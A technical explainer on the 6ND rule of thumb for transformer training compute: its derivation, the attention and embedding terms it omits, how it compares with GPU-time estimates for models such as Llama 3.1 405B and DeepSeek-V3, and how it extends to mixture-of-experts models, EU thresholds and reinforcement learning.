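# The C ≈ 6ND rule for estimating AI training compute

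## How the factor of six was derived, 2018 to 2020

C ≈ 6ND is a rule of thumb for estimating the computation needed to train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Researchers at OpenAI set out the rule in 2020. It is appealing because it needs only two numbers, and a developer may publish both without disclosing details of its chips.

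People estimate training compute because models trained with more of it tend to perform better. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that follows trends in AI, gives this as the reason for reporting compute, since accurate comparisons between models depend on it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", adds the practical reason that compute is much easier to quantify than algorithms or data, the other two sources of progress. Forecasters now extrapolate from such estimates and legislators have written compute thresholds into law, so an error in an estimate can affect both forecasts and how the law is applied.

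Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. Papers from OpenAI often use the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. FLOP counts can differ because chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, and some software counts the pair as one operation. The 6ND rule is based on counting the pair as two. Epoch AI also counts two, which matches how chipmakers state peak speeds.

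Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, nearly all of them weights in large matrices. Tokens are the units of text the model processes and predicts, often parts of words. Training alternates between two computations. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token from the ones before it, and the loss measures how far these predictions are from the real text. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the layers to calculate how a small change to each parameter would change the loss. An algorithm called the optimizer uses these values, called gradients, to adjust the parameters.

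OpenAI's 2018 analysis already used the factors of two and three that multiply to six. It estimated training compute by counting the operations in the model or, where a paper gave too little detail for that, from the number of GPUs, the training time and an assumed utilisation. Its example of counting was a ResNet, an image-recognition network that performs 11.4 billion multiply-adds on each image. The calculation doubles that number because a multiply-add is two FLOP, triples it to cover the backward pass as well as the forward pass, and multiplies by 1.2 million images and 128 passes through the dataset, giving about 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

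Someone still had to find the 11.4 billion figure for a forward pass in the paper or add it up layer by layer. The parameter count doesn't give the compute for an image network of this kind, because the network applies the same weights at many positions in the picture. A standard transformer uses each weight once per token, so the compute for a forward pass can be calculated directly from the size of the model.

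### From one matrix multiplication to 6N

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers who worked at Google DeepMind, derives the rule from a single matrix multiplication. A layer that turns P input numbers per token into M output numbers has a matrix of P × M weights. Each output is a sum of P products, which takes P multiplications and P − 1 additions, or about 2P operations, so all M outputs take about 2PM. Each weight therefore accounts for about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, and a model with N weights takes about 2N FLOP per token in the forward pass.

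For the backward pass, stack the inputs for all tokens into a matrix X, so that the layer computes Y = XW, and call the loss L. By the time the backward pass reaches this layer, the computer already knows ∂L/∂Y, the effect of the layer's outputs on the loss. It then needs two more products:

- the gradient of the weights, ∂L/∂W = Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y), which the optimizer uses to change W;
- the gradient of the inputs, ∂L/∂X = (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ, which the layer below needs, because its outputs are this layer's inputs.

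Both products involve the same three dimensions as the forward multiplication (tokens, P and M), arranged differently, so each also takes 2PM operations per token. Over the whole model, that comes to 2N for the weight gradients and 2N for the input gradients. Adding the forward pass's 2N gives 6N per token, or 6ND over D tokens. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math 101* (2023) writes the same sum as 2ND forward plus 4ND backward.

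The rule ignores a few small details. The first layer needs no input gradient, since no layer lies below it. The optimizer performs a handful of operations per parameter, but only once per batch, and a batch may hold half a million tokens or more. The rule also leaves out any forward-pass computation that a run repeats because it lacks the memory to store the results. EleutherAI puts the maximum at one extra forward pass, which would make the true total 8ND.

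### The count for a whole transformer

Some of a transformer's arithmetic involves no weights, so the argument from one matrix needs checking against the full architecture. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) checked it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, as groundwork for studying how a language model's loss falls with size, data and compute. A transformer is a stack of identical layers, each with an attention block, in which tokens draw on information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The width is how many numbers represent each token between layers. The context length is how many tokens the model processes together.

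The table restates their itemised count for the standard shape, where the feed-forward block is four times as wide as the rest of the layer.

| Operation | Parameters | Forward FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup | (vocabulary + context) × width | 4 × width |
| Attention: queries, keys, values | 3 × layers × width² | 6 × layers × width² |
| Attention: comparing tokens | none | 2 × layers × context × width |
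| Attention: output projection | layers × width² | 2 × layers × width² |
| Feed-forward block | 8 × layers × width² | 16 × layers × width² |
| Output layer | none listed | 2 × width × vocabulary |

Leaving aside the first and last rows, the parameters add up to the paper's equation 2.1:

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

and the operations to its equation 2.2:

C(forward) ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context × width

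The 2N is the familiar one multiplication and one addition per weight. The second term is the cost of comparing tokens with one another, and no parameter count can capture it, because it grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped it. To see what that costs, divide it by the part they kept, which is 24 × layers × width². The layers cancel, as does one factor of width, and what remains is

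context / (12 × width)

This explains the condition they attach to the rule, that the width should exceed a twelfth of the context length. Taken literally, the condition is weak, because at the boundary the dropped term is as large as the part kept and the rule leaves out half of the compute. The approximation depends on most of their models being far wider than the minimum, which they note next. At their usual context of 1,024 tokens, the dropped term is about 5% of 2N for a 48-layer model of width 1,600, but 67% for a two-layer model of width 128, which was also in the study. They list the omission among their caveats and warn that it could distort their results where the context is very long.

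Other authors give an attention term twice as large. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, counts every pair of tokens in the context, which makes the ratio context / (6 × width). *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the mismatch likely arises because a language model's attention is causal. Each token attends only to the tokens before it, so on average only half the pairs matter. *How To Scale Your Model* also counts every pair but assumes a more recent feed-forward design with three matrices instead of two. That raises the weights per layer from 12 × width² to 16 × width² and gives a ratio of context / (8 × width). At that ratio, a model about 8,000 wide would need a context of about 64,000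 tokens before attention used as much compute as everything else.

### Which parameters belong in N

The table's first and last rows concern the vocabulary. At the input, the model converts each token into a list of numbers by looking up a row in the embedding matrix. This matrix can hold a great many parameters, but reading a row takes almost no arithmetic, and Epoch AI counts it as zero. At the output, the model multiplies its final numbers by a matrix of the same size to score every token in the vocabulary. This is an ordinary matrix multiplication, so the rule of six applies. The accurate N therefore excludes the input matrix and includes the output matrix. Many models use a single matrix for both, in which case counting it once gives the correct N.

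Kaplan and colleagues left out both the embeddings and the output layer. They excluded the embeddings because models of different depths fell on different curves when loss was plotted against total parameters, but on a single curve once the embeddings were removed. Porian and colleagues suspect that the output layer was left out of the compute count because it shared its matrix with the embeddings. In their own models, the omission removes 8% of N at 902 million parameters and 94% at 5 million.

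Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, included the embedding matrices in both the parameter count and the FLOP count. They also compared 6ND with a full FLOP count that included attention. For six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, the full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the 6ND estimate.

This accounting detail helped to produce one of the better-known disagreements in the field. Both papers examined how a developer with a growing compute budget should divide it between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows as C^0.50. With ten times the compute, a developer following the first result would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times the data. Under the second result, both would grow by a factor of 3.2.

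In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the gap to which parameters were counted. Embeddings grow in proportion to a model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly as the cube of the width if depth and width increase together. Embeddings therefore make up most of the parameters in small models but only a small share in large ones. In Chinchilla's family of models, the two parts are equal at around 10 million non-embedding parameters. Kaplan's models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on both sides of that point. Omitting the embeddings lowers N and C by the same factor, which is largest for the smallest models. On a logarithmic plot, both quantities then rise more steeply by the same amount, so the slope of N against C increases from a half towards one.

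To test this, Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's fitted loss formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes, and counted only non-embedding parameters. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, depending on which of two published fits they used. They then trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. In those runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they counted only non-embedding parameters.

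Those models are very small, and Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence on the size of the effect, from more than 900 training runs with models of up to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's setup without its later correction for batch size, for which the original exponent was 0.88. Their reproduction gave 0.86 on one dataset, and counting the output layer lowered it to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the step size rises, and tuning the optimizer separately for each model size closed most of the remaining gap to 0.50. Across their two datasets, counting the output layer accounted for roughly 40 to 50% of the total gap, which made it the largest single cause in their experiments, though a smaller one than Pearce and Song's account implies. Because the error shrinks as models grow, it has little effect on an estimate for one large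 model but can distort a trend fitted across many sizes.

The rule also assumes that the model is dense, meaning that every parameter counted in N is used for every token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the formula for the pretraining of Qwen3 models because they are dense. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, need a different N.

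### GPT-3 as a worked example

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so Equation 2.1 gives 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 173.9 billion parameters. The embeddings, for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context length of 2,048 tokens, add about 0.6 billion. At this scale, it hardly matters whether N includes them. The total is roughly 174.6 billion, which people round to 175 billion.

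D is 300 billion. That is the number of tokens processed, which differs from the number of distinct tokens in the dataset: the training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web. The rule counts every repeat, since a second reading costs as much arithmetic as the first. The estimate is then

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

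*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. It calculates the factor of six as two operations per active parameter for each token, multiplied by three to account for the backward pass. The paper's table of training compute also includes T5, an earlier Google model with separate halves for reading and writing text. Only half of T5's parameters are active for any one token, so its entry uses three FLOP per parameter instead of six.

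"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves out attention because it typically takes less than 10% of the compute in the models the paper lists. For GPT-3 itself, the ratio context / (12 × width) is 1.4%, which would add about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The true figure is lower because some of GPT-3's layers compare only nearby tokens. For the smallest model in the GPT-3 family, which has a width of 768 and the same context, the ratio is 22% before adjusting for such layers.

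Brown and colleagues got 3.14 by the same multiplication, and it differs from 3.15 only because they used 174.6 billion parameters instead of the rounded 175 billion. The closeness of the two figures is therefore not evidence that the rule is accurate.

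## Checking the count against GPU time, 2022 to 2025

Properly testing the 6ND rule requires an estimate based on different information. Jaime Sevilla and four colleagues described one, the GPU-time estimate, in Epoch AI's January 2022 guide to estimating training compute. It uses the chips and how long they ran, whereas operation counting uses the model's architecture and the amount of training data. The guide develops both methods, which OpenAI had used in 2018.

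The guide's formula for operation counting is

C ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × epochs

A connection is one use of a weight, and an epoch is one pass through the dataset. The factor of 2 counts a multiplication and an addition for each connection, and the factor of 3 covers the forward and backward passes. Unlike an image network, a language model has about as many connections as parameters, so the number of connections is roughly N. Each token counts as an example, so examples × epochs is D, and the formula becomes 6ND. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the organisation fills in its database of models, still uses this formula and notes that it reduces to the 6ND rule.

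The formula for GPU time is

C ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

The peak speed comes from the chipmaker's datasheet. Training runs fall well short of it because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. The guide recommends assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, though Epoch AI's researchers said when they announced it that they were unsure which rate was best. Reported rates for language models in the guide include 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. The researchers' own tests of convolutional networks on single GPUs gave 30 to 75%. Epoch AI now gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs.

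The guide's worked example is Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that learned to generate pictures. OpenAI had reported that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one NVIDIA V100 chip for 2,500 days. It had not reported the number format, so the guide assumes 16-bit arithmetic, as seemed likely for a big company's model of that date. The V100's peak in that format is 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, the estimate is

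2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The V100-days figure comes from OpenAI, but the number format and the utilisation are both guesses. At 50% utilisation, the estimate for the same run would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

### How closely the two methods agree

For a few models, Epoch AI's researchers had enough information to calculate both estimates, which never differed by more than a factor of 1.7, or about 0.23 orders of magnitude. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database. They found an average difference of a factor of about 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. This sample is larger, but the comparison is hardly independent, since the data are Epoch AI's and two of the study's four authors, Sevilla and Lennart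 Heim, also wrote the 2022 guide. The sample also contains only models whose developers disclosed the necessary details, and one would expect the smallest errors for those models.

Epoch AI allows for more error than this in its database. It labels an entry "confident" if the 90% confidence interval is within a factor of 3, "likely" if it is within a factor of 10 and "speculative" if it is within a factor of about 31. An estimate that has to assume a utilisation between 30 and 50% still counts as "confident". GPT-4 is labelled "speculative" because its estimate depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Each label reflects the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests.

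These comparisons mix errors in the formula with errors in the numbers people put into it. Checking the formula against a full operation count for the same model and data isolates the errors in the formula. In the comparison by Hoffmann and colleagues, the largest gap was 10%, at 305 million parameters, with smaller gaps for smaller and larger models. Full counts can also differ from one another. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while the original Gopher paper gives 5.76 × 10²³. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this 9% difference to their slightly more accurate calculation.

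An unusual model shape can make the error much larger. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of very deep transformers, includes a model with 63 layers and a width of only 256. It has 75.5 million parameters and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The detailed count is 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1.8 times as much. The number of steps and the batch size imply a context of about 2,048 tokens, eight times the width, and at that ratio comparing tokens takes a substantial share of the compute. Frontier models are far wider, but people often fit scaling trends to small models.

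### Llama 3.1 405B both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model of 2024, for outsiders to try both methods. The model is dense and has 405 billion parameters. It trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, a figure repeated by Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, a set of technical notes on the model. The rule gives

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which matches the training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ in Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵. They mention that about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and the rest used about 8,000.

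The attention term that Kaplan and colleagues dropped accounts for the gap. As a share of 2N, it is layers × width × context / N. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so the term adds 4.2% at a context of 8,192 tokens and 67% at 131,072. Weighting these by 95% and 5% of the tokens gives

0.95 × 4.2% + 0.05 × 67% ≈ 7.3%

and raises the estimate to 4.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the JRC study's figure. The long texts make up a twentieth of the data but cause nearly half of the correction. This version of the term counts only the earlier tokens that each token can attend to. Counting every pair would double the correction to about 15%, so Erben and colleagues probably used the smaller version. Their count may still be slightly high, because Meta lengthened the context in six stages over about 800 billion tokens and only the last stages reached the full length.

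For the GPU-time estimate, Meta reports 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips for this model. (The 39.3 million hours in the same table cover two smaller models as well.) NVIDIA gives the H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic as 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At full speed, the chips could have performed

30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Meta's paper reports utilisation of 38 to 43%, depending on the stage of training, which reduces this to 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Those rates apply only while the chips are training, and useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, according to the paper. With 41% utilisation and 90% useful time, the estimate is 4.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

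| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6ND | 3.79 × 10²⁵ |
| 6ND plus attention to earlier tokens | 4.07 × 10²⁵ |
| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU time, 30% utilisation assumed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU time, 50% utilisation assumed | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU time, Meta's 38 to 43% | 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU time, 41% with 90% useful time | 4.05 × 10²⁵ |

The two rows with an assumed rate are estimates an outsider could have made without Meta's utilisation figures, and they are within a factor of 1.5 of the rule. Much of the close match in the last row follows from the way Meta measured utilisation, so it is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks.

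### Why a reported utilisation can return the original count

The figure that developers usually publish is model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Chips don't normally report how many useful operations they have performed, so engineers measure how many tokens the run processes per second and multiply by a theoretical cost per token:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (chips × peak speed)

Putting this into the GPU-time formula cancels both the chips and the peak speed:

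chips × time × peak speed × MFU = tokens per second × time × FLOP per token = D × FLOP per token

If the engineers used 6N as the compute per token, the estimate from GPU time is 6ND again. In Llama's case, the agreement shows that Meta's chip-hours, training speed and token count are consistent with one another. The comparison would expose a badly misreported D, but not an error in the factor of six, because that factor is on both sides.

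The standard tools all calculate MFU from a theoretical FLOP count. NVIDIA's benchmark instructions for Llama 3.1 405B use a theoretical count per training sequence. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of training infrastructure, takes its timing from detailed recordings of GPU activity but still estimates the FLOP per token from the architecture. *Planner-R1* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, is explicitly circular. It calculates compute by multiplying the MFU reported by the training software by time, the number of GPUs and the same peak speed that the software uses, so that the result will match the software's own calculation. It also omits the compute used to generate the model's answers, for which the software reports no MFU.

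Engineers differ over which operations to count per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) uses 6N plus an attention term that counts every pair of tokens. NVIDIA's figure for an 8,192-token sequence, 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, is 9% above 6N per token, close to the 8.4% that counting every pair would add. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 6 × active parameters and leaves out attention because it was only about 2% of the total in that model's pretraining. In the small models of *ForgeTrain* (2026), attention accounts for 15 to 27% of the operations, and leaving it out would lower the reported MFU by the same proportion. An estimate that multiplies GPU time by a developer's MFU therefore depends on which operations the developer counted.

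MFU also leaves out some of the work that chips do. A run short of memory can discard the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, and recalculate them later. This technique, activation checkpointing, raises the operations executed from 6ND to as much as 8ND. An estimate from MFU gives the theoretical 6ND, while a count of executed operations would be up to a third higher. For Llama 3 the difference should be small, because Meta avoided activation checkpointing when training on 8,000-token sequences. Hagemann and colleagues also got their fastest training without it, although FlashAttention, the attention software they used, always recalculates some activations within the attention block.

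Epoch AI's researchers tried to measure training compute directly with several software profilers, including NVIDIA's and PyTorch's, but found none that handled a full training step reliably. The tools overcounted some operations and ignored others, though those that covered only the forward pass worked. The published comparisons therefore set one estimate against another, without a trusted measurement of the true total.

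### What makes GPU time uncertain

An estimate that doesn't rely on a reported MFU is more independent, but it needs more guesses, such as which number format was used in training. An H100's peak is 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit peak, so confusing the two doubles or halves the estimate. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100. Its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits, and those details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

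A reported utilisation can also be relative to a peak other than NVIDIA's stated one. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, each H100 averaged 558 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is 56% of NVIDIA's stated peak but 70% of the 794.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s the study treats as achievable. Multiplying NVIDIA's stated peak by 70% would therefore overstate the compute by a quarter.

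Chip-hours often include time when no training happened. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B. In the Beam run, MFU was 21% once training was running steadily but 18% when averaged over all executed steps, because training was slow after each restart. Benchmarks tend to leave out these delays. Hagemann and colleagues reached an MFU of 70.5% with a 13-billion-parameter model, but measured it over nine training steps and excluded a slow first step.

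An outsider who assumed 30% utilization, Epoch AI's original default, would overstate the compute of a run like Beam's by a factor of 1.7 and understate that of a run like Hagemann's by a factor of 2.3. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60%, which seems safer than Epoch AI's 30 to 50% when little is known about a run.

### Mistakes in layer-by-layer counts

Counting operations avoids these guesses but requires a correct description of the network, which is easy to get wrong. Epoch AI makes a mistake in its own example, the larger model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer. That model represents each token with 1,024 numbers and has 16 attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention calculation. Each head reads all 1,024 numbers and turns them into lists of 64. Epoch AI enters 64 as the size of both the input and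 the output, though the input size should be 1,024, and arrives at 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the whole training run.

With an input of 1,024, the cost of one attention block rises from 2.6 to 8.5 million FLOP per token. Each of the six encoder-decoder pairs has three such blocks and two feed-forward blocks of 16.8 million FLOP each. Adding the output layer, a forward pass takes about 4.15 × 10⁸ FLOP per token instead of 3.1 × 10⁸. The model trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, so the total is

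3 × 4.15 × 10⁸ × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

With the paper's 213 million parameters, 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The full parameter count is appropriate here because each batch held about 25,000 tokens in each of two languages, with one set passing through the encoder and the other through the decoder. The method expected to be more exact gave a figure that was 25% too low, while the 6ND estimate was within 3% of the corrected figure.

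A check on the parameter count failed to catch the mistake because two errors nearly cancel. On its current page, Epoch AI adds up the parameters in the same way, gets 210 million and notes that this matches the paper. The narrow input leaves out about 53 million attention parameters, while counting three separate vocabulary matrices adds about 61 million, because the paper's model shares a single one.

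The 2022 guide contains a larger mistake in an invented example, a network that processes sequences of images. The guide's table correctly calculates the compute for an image filter from the filter's size, here 5 × 5. The worked example uses the size of the whole image, 400 × 400, and gets 1.02 × 10¹² FLOP per image for a layer that needs 1.6 × 10⁸. With the other layers included, the total is about 700 times too high. Epoch AI's current table also has the formula with the image size in it. The example wasn't an estimate for a real model, but the 6ND rule offers a quick check against such mistakes only for transformers, not for image networks.

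### Which method to prefer

Epoch AI recommends operation counting whenever there is enough information, because utilisation is hard to estimate, and suggests using GPU time as a sanity check. This suits researchers who work from published papers, because a developer is more likely to disclose parameters and tokens than a reliable record of how its chips were used. For an ordinary transformer, the formula's error is also usually smaller than the error from guessing utilisation.

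Erben and colleagues mainly recommend hardware records for regulation, because the calculation is simple, works with any training technique, and reveals less about the model's design. A regulator could also check the chip-hours with a cloud provider, whereas checking N and D means seeing details that companies treat as trade secrets. The main drawback is that the records can't separate different kinds of work done on the same chips, which matters if the law counts only some kinds.

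Despite this preference, the study proposes that developers report both estimates and that regulators use an average of the two. The main text recommends the geometric mean and the annex the harmonic mean, but the difference is small. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the averages are 1.18 and 1.17 times the lower one. The study also expects the hardware figure to act as a ceiling that would reveal uncounted training. But it asks developers to record MFU, and a figure calculated from MFU covers only the operations the developer chose to count. Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed gives a loose ceiling that doesn't depend on the developer's count. For Llama 3.1 405B, this ceiling is 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times the 6ND estimate.

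## Adapting the rule to newer training methods and to EU law, 2023 to 2026

The 6ND rule suits a dense model that learns from existing text. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which changes what N should be. Many also learn partly from text that a model generated for training, and the factor of six doesn't include the compute used to generate it. In the EU, where legal duties depend on training compute, regulators have had to decide how much of this extra compute counts.

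### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block in most layers with many small ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few highest-scoring experts process it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, sends each token to eight of 256 experts, plus one expert shared by all tokens.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts that a token is not routed to do no arithmetic for it in the forward or backward pass. The six operations per weight therefore apply only to the active parameters, so N should count only those. All the experts are still trained, because different tokens go to different experts. The chips must hold all of them in memory, so the total parameter count affects how much memory a run needs.

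DeepSeek (2024) reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times the correct figure. This would put the model well above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, although the correct figure is a third of that level.

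The rule leaves out a larger share of training compute for DeepSeek-V3 than for a dense model. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report training compute of 250 billion FLOP per token at a context of 4,096 tokens, while 6N is 222 billion. Attention seems to explain the gap. They report a speed of 385 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip if they count only attention to earlier tokens, and 432 × 10¹² if they count every pair. The difference, about 30 billion FLOP per token, is half of the full attention calculation. Attention to earlier tokens is the other half, and subtracting it from 250 billion leaves 220 billion, almost exactly 6N. Attention therefore adds about 13%, compared with 4% for Llama 3.1 405B at twice the context. Using experts reduces computation in the feed-forward blocks but not in attention, so attention makes up a larger share of the total.

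DeepSeek-V3 also shows how much the number format matters in a GPU-time estimate. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. DeepSeek ran most matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format (FP8) instead of the usual 16-bit one (BF16).

| Peak speed used | FLOP possible in the reported hours | Utilisation implied by 6ND | Utilisation with attention included |
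|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 39% |
| FP8, twice as fast | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 17% | 19% |

Zhao and colleagues report 38.9% of the BF16 peak. They calculated this from the same 250 billion FLOP per token, so its match with the table is partly circular, as it was for Llama 3.1 405B. Neither peak applies to the whole run, because DeepSeek kept attention and the output layer in higher precision.

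Erben and colleagues also use active parameters for N, and they adjust the rule for models trained with some weights frozen. A frozen weight takes four operations per token instead of six, because the chips skip its weight gradient but still pass gradients through it. Their formula is (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D. "Active" has to mean trainable in this formula, but in the paper's preceding sentence it means used for a given token. Applying the formula to DeepSeek-V3 with the earlier meaning would overstate its compute by a factor of 12.

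Another of their adjustments looks wrong. They suggest that the factor of six could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, a design with one-bit weights that replaces multiplications with additions. They got this number by dividing six by a 38-fold saving in energy, not operations. Removing every multiplication would still leave about 3ND additions. The suggestion also conflicts with their advice to count all operations equally, whatever the precision.

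### The cost of generating training data

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers to a set of problems, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes a forward pass, at about 2N FLOP, and training on it takes the usual 6N, for a total of about 8N per token. Some methods also run a frozen copy of the model over every answer to keep the new version from drifting too far, which adds another 2N. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also uses 8 operations per parameter per token for reinforcement learning, plus a variable amount, compared with 6 for ordinary training.

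The cost rises quickly when developers discard most of what a model writes. If they keep one sample in k, and the samples are of similar length, each token used in training costs

2N × k + 6N

If the model being trained, or one of equal size, generates the samples, keeping one in ten takes 26N FLOP per trained token, more than four times the 6N given by the 6ND rule. Keeping one in a hundred takes 206N, as does keeping one in ten from a generator ten times as large.

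Search can make generation use even more compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. The program explored many possible continuations before choosing each move, which took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on the move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the training step would leave out more than 99% of the compute.

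Preference tuning sits at the other extreme. Developers show the model pairs of answers, one better than the other, and train it to favour the better one. Erben and colleagues work through Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that went through this stage on about 150 million tokens. Training cost 6N per token and a frozen reference copy cost 2N:

8 × 405 × 10⁹ × 150 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

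Pretraining had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 80,000 times as much as the tuning. The tuning still raised the model's average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. The calculation leaves out the compute used to write and grade the answers, work done partly by other models. For supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that Llama 3 405B took 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of pretraining.

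### How large reinforcement learning has become

Post-training, including reinforcement learning, took 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%. Erben and colleagues cite an outside estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that followed in January 2025. They add that they wouldn't have expected such a shift a year earlier.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, give more detailed figures for Olmo 3, a family of open models from Ai2. The 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million GPU-hours. Turning it into the reasoning version took another 96,561, or 8% of the final model's total, nearly all of it for reinforcement learning. When they include experiments and failed runs for the whole family, the share for reinforcement learning rises to about 17%.

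A share of GPU-hours can be very different from a share of FLOP. The Olmo 3 training process used about 18.7 billion tokens in this model's reinforcement learning, so at 8N per token the compute was

8 × 32 × 10⁹ × 18.7 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

The chips were H100s, which could have performed 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP in the reported hours, so the implied utilisation is 1.4%. This estimate leaves out attention and any answers discarded before training, but even five times as much computation would raise utilisation to only 7%. If the base model trained at 40% utilisation, it took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would then account for about 0.3% of the final model's training FLOP, but 8% of its GPU-hours.

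The gap arises because a model generates one token at a time, and for each one the chips must read the weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips assigned to training were idle about 75% of the time while the answers were generated. Applying an ordinary 40% utilisation to these GPU-hours would overstate the compute by a factor of almost 30. For reinforcement learning, counting tokens is much more reliable than estimating compute from GPU time and an assumed utilisation.

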